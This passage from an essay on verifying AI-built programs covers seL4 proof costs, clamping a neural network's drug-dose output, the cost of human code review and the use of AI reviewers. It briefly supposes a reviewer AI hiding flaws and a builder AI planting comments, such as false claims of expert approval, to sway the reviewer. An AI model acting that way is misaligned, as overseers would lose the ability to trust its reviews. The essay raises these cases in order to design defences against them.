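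Kumar's proof attracted attention because a refutation of the Collatz conjecture would be astonishing. A false proof that a successor meets its specification would be the result everyone hoped for, so fewer people might look for a mistake. Even so, checking the proof checker is one of the smaller parts of the verification work, because a checker is a short program and its many users share the work of finding bugs.

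### Learned parts and later changes

If a successor still contains a neural network, proved code around the network can limit the harm it does. Suppose a hospital uses a network to suggest doses of a drug, and 40 milligrams is the most that any patient may receive. A line of code replaces the suggestion x with

dose = min(x, 40),

which means the smaller of the two numbers. The dose is at most 40 whatever the network suggests, so the proof doesn't depend on understanding the network. The hospital still has to find out whether the network might suggest 40 milligrams for a patient who needs 5. The code has made the remaining problem smaller, but hasn't solved it.

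This wouldn't help much with a sparse network that did the whole job, because nearly everything it did would depend on learned weights.

When a proved program changes, its proof must change too, and the length of the code change is a poor guide to how much checking it will need. Klein and colleagues took a day to add a simple new function to the seL4 kernel and less than a week to update the proof. Another feature changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, or 17% of the original proof effort, because several facts that the rest of the proof relied on no longer held.

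After the proof, the seL4 developers no longer had to make one common kind of change, fixing code that fails to follow its specification, because the verified code had no such faults. But they kept adding features and support for new chips, and by 2022 the proofs had grown to more than a million lines, according to *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022). In 2024, only 18 of the kernel's 32 configurations were verified, according to a seL4 progress report, so a company that chose one of the other 14 would be running a version that the full proof doesn't cover.

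An AI that could repair proofs quickly would remove most of this work. People would still have to decide whether each change to the specification was acceptable, and an AI that builds quickly could propose many changes a day.

### Reading 100 million lines

Without a proof, people have to read the code. The constructability proposal estimated that a person's concepts might fit into 100 million lines. At 200 lines an hour, one reading would take

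100,000,000 ÷ 200 = 500,000 hours,

or 250 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. At $100 an hour, it would cost $50 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. A thousand reviewers could finish in three months.

Understanding the program, catching its flaws and keeping up with its changes are therefore bigger obstacles than money. Each of the thousand reviewers would read a thousandth of the program, and nobody would understand it as a whole. One reading would also miss many flaws, since developers in the Zurich experiments often missed them in changes of about 150 lines. If the builder then kept rewriting 1% of the program every day, 625 people would have to read full-time to keep up, even if they read only the new lines.

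Proving such a program correct by hand would take far more work, so much that only AI could write the proof. At seL4's rate of 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, the proof would take people about 230,000 person-years. Klein and colleagues' lower estimate of 6 person-years for a similar kernel would still give about 69,000. These figures assume that the effort grows in proportion to the code, which may be optimistic because larger programs have more parts that affect one another.

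Even if AI wrote a proof of everything the program does, people would still have to read the specification. seL4's specification has 56% as many lines as its C code. At the same ratio, the specification for 100 million lines of code would have about 56 million lines, and one reading would take about 140 person-years. To read much less, people would have to settle for proofs of a few short properties, such as that the program never sends out private data, and leave the rest of its behaviour unproved.

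### What AI reviewers would change

AI reviewers could do most of the reading. If they read the 100 million lines in a day and raised one false alarm for every 10,000 lines, people would have 10,000 false alarms to investigate. At half an hour each, that would take 5,000 hours, or 2.5 person-years, a hundredth of the time people would need to read the code themselves.

AI systems have become much better at finding bugs in code. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation writes in another abstract for the seL4 summit that AI analysis of code was mostly an annoyance in early 2025 but was finding critical vulnerabilities by early 2026. The bug that Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example, because it was in a program that experts had written with great care.

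When an AI reviewer reports a flaw, people can usually confirm it by running the program on the input that causes the problem, so they don't have to trust the reviewer. But if it reports that a module has no flaws, there is no such input to test, and the reviewer might have missed a flaw or hidden one. People would therefore have to trust AI reviewers most when the reviewers approve a design.

A reviewer that shares weights or training data with the builder is a poor choice, since it may have the same blind spots. The builder could also write text to influence the reviewer, such as a comment claiming that experts have already approved a strange rule. People could delete the comments before the review, but this would also make an honest builder's code harder to understand.

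Where possible, the best solution is to ask the reviewer for a proof. If the reviewer claims that a module never sends out patients' names, it can state this formally and prove it. The verifier then only has to read the statement and run a proof checker, so the reviewer's honesty no longer matters. Some claims can't be stated formally, such as the claim that the medical advice is sensible. For these, people still have to rely on the reviewer's opinion or examine the advice themselves.
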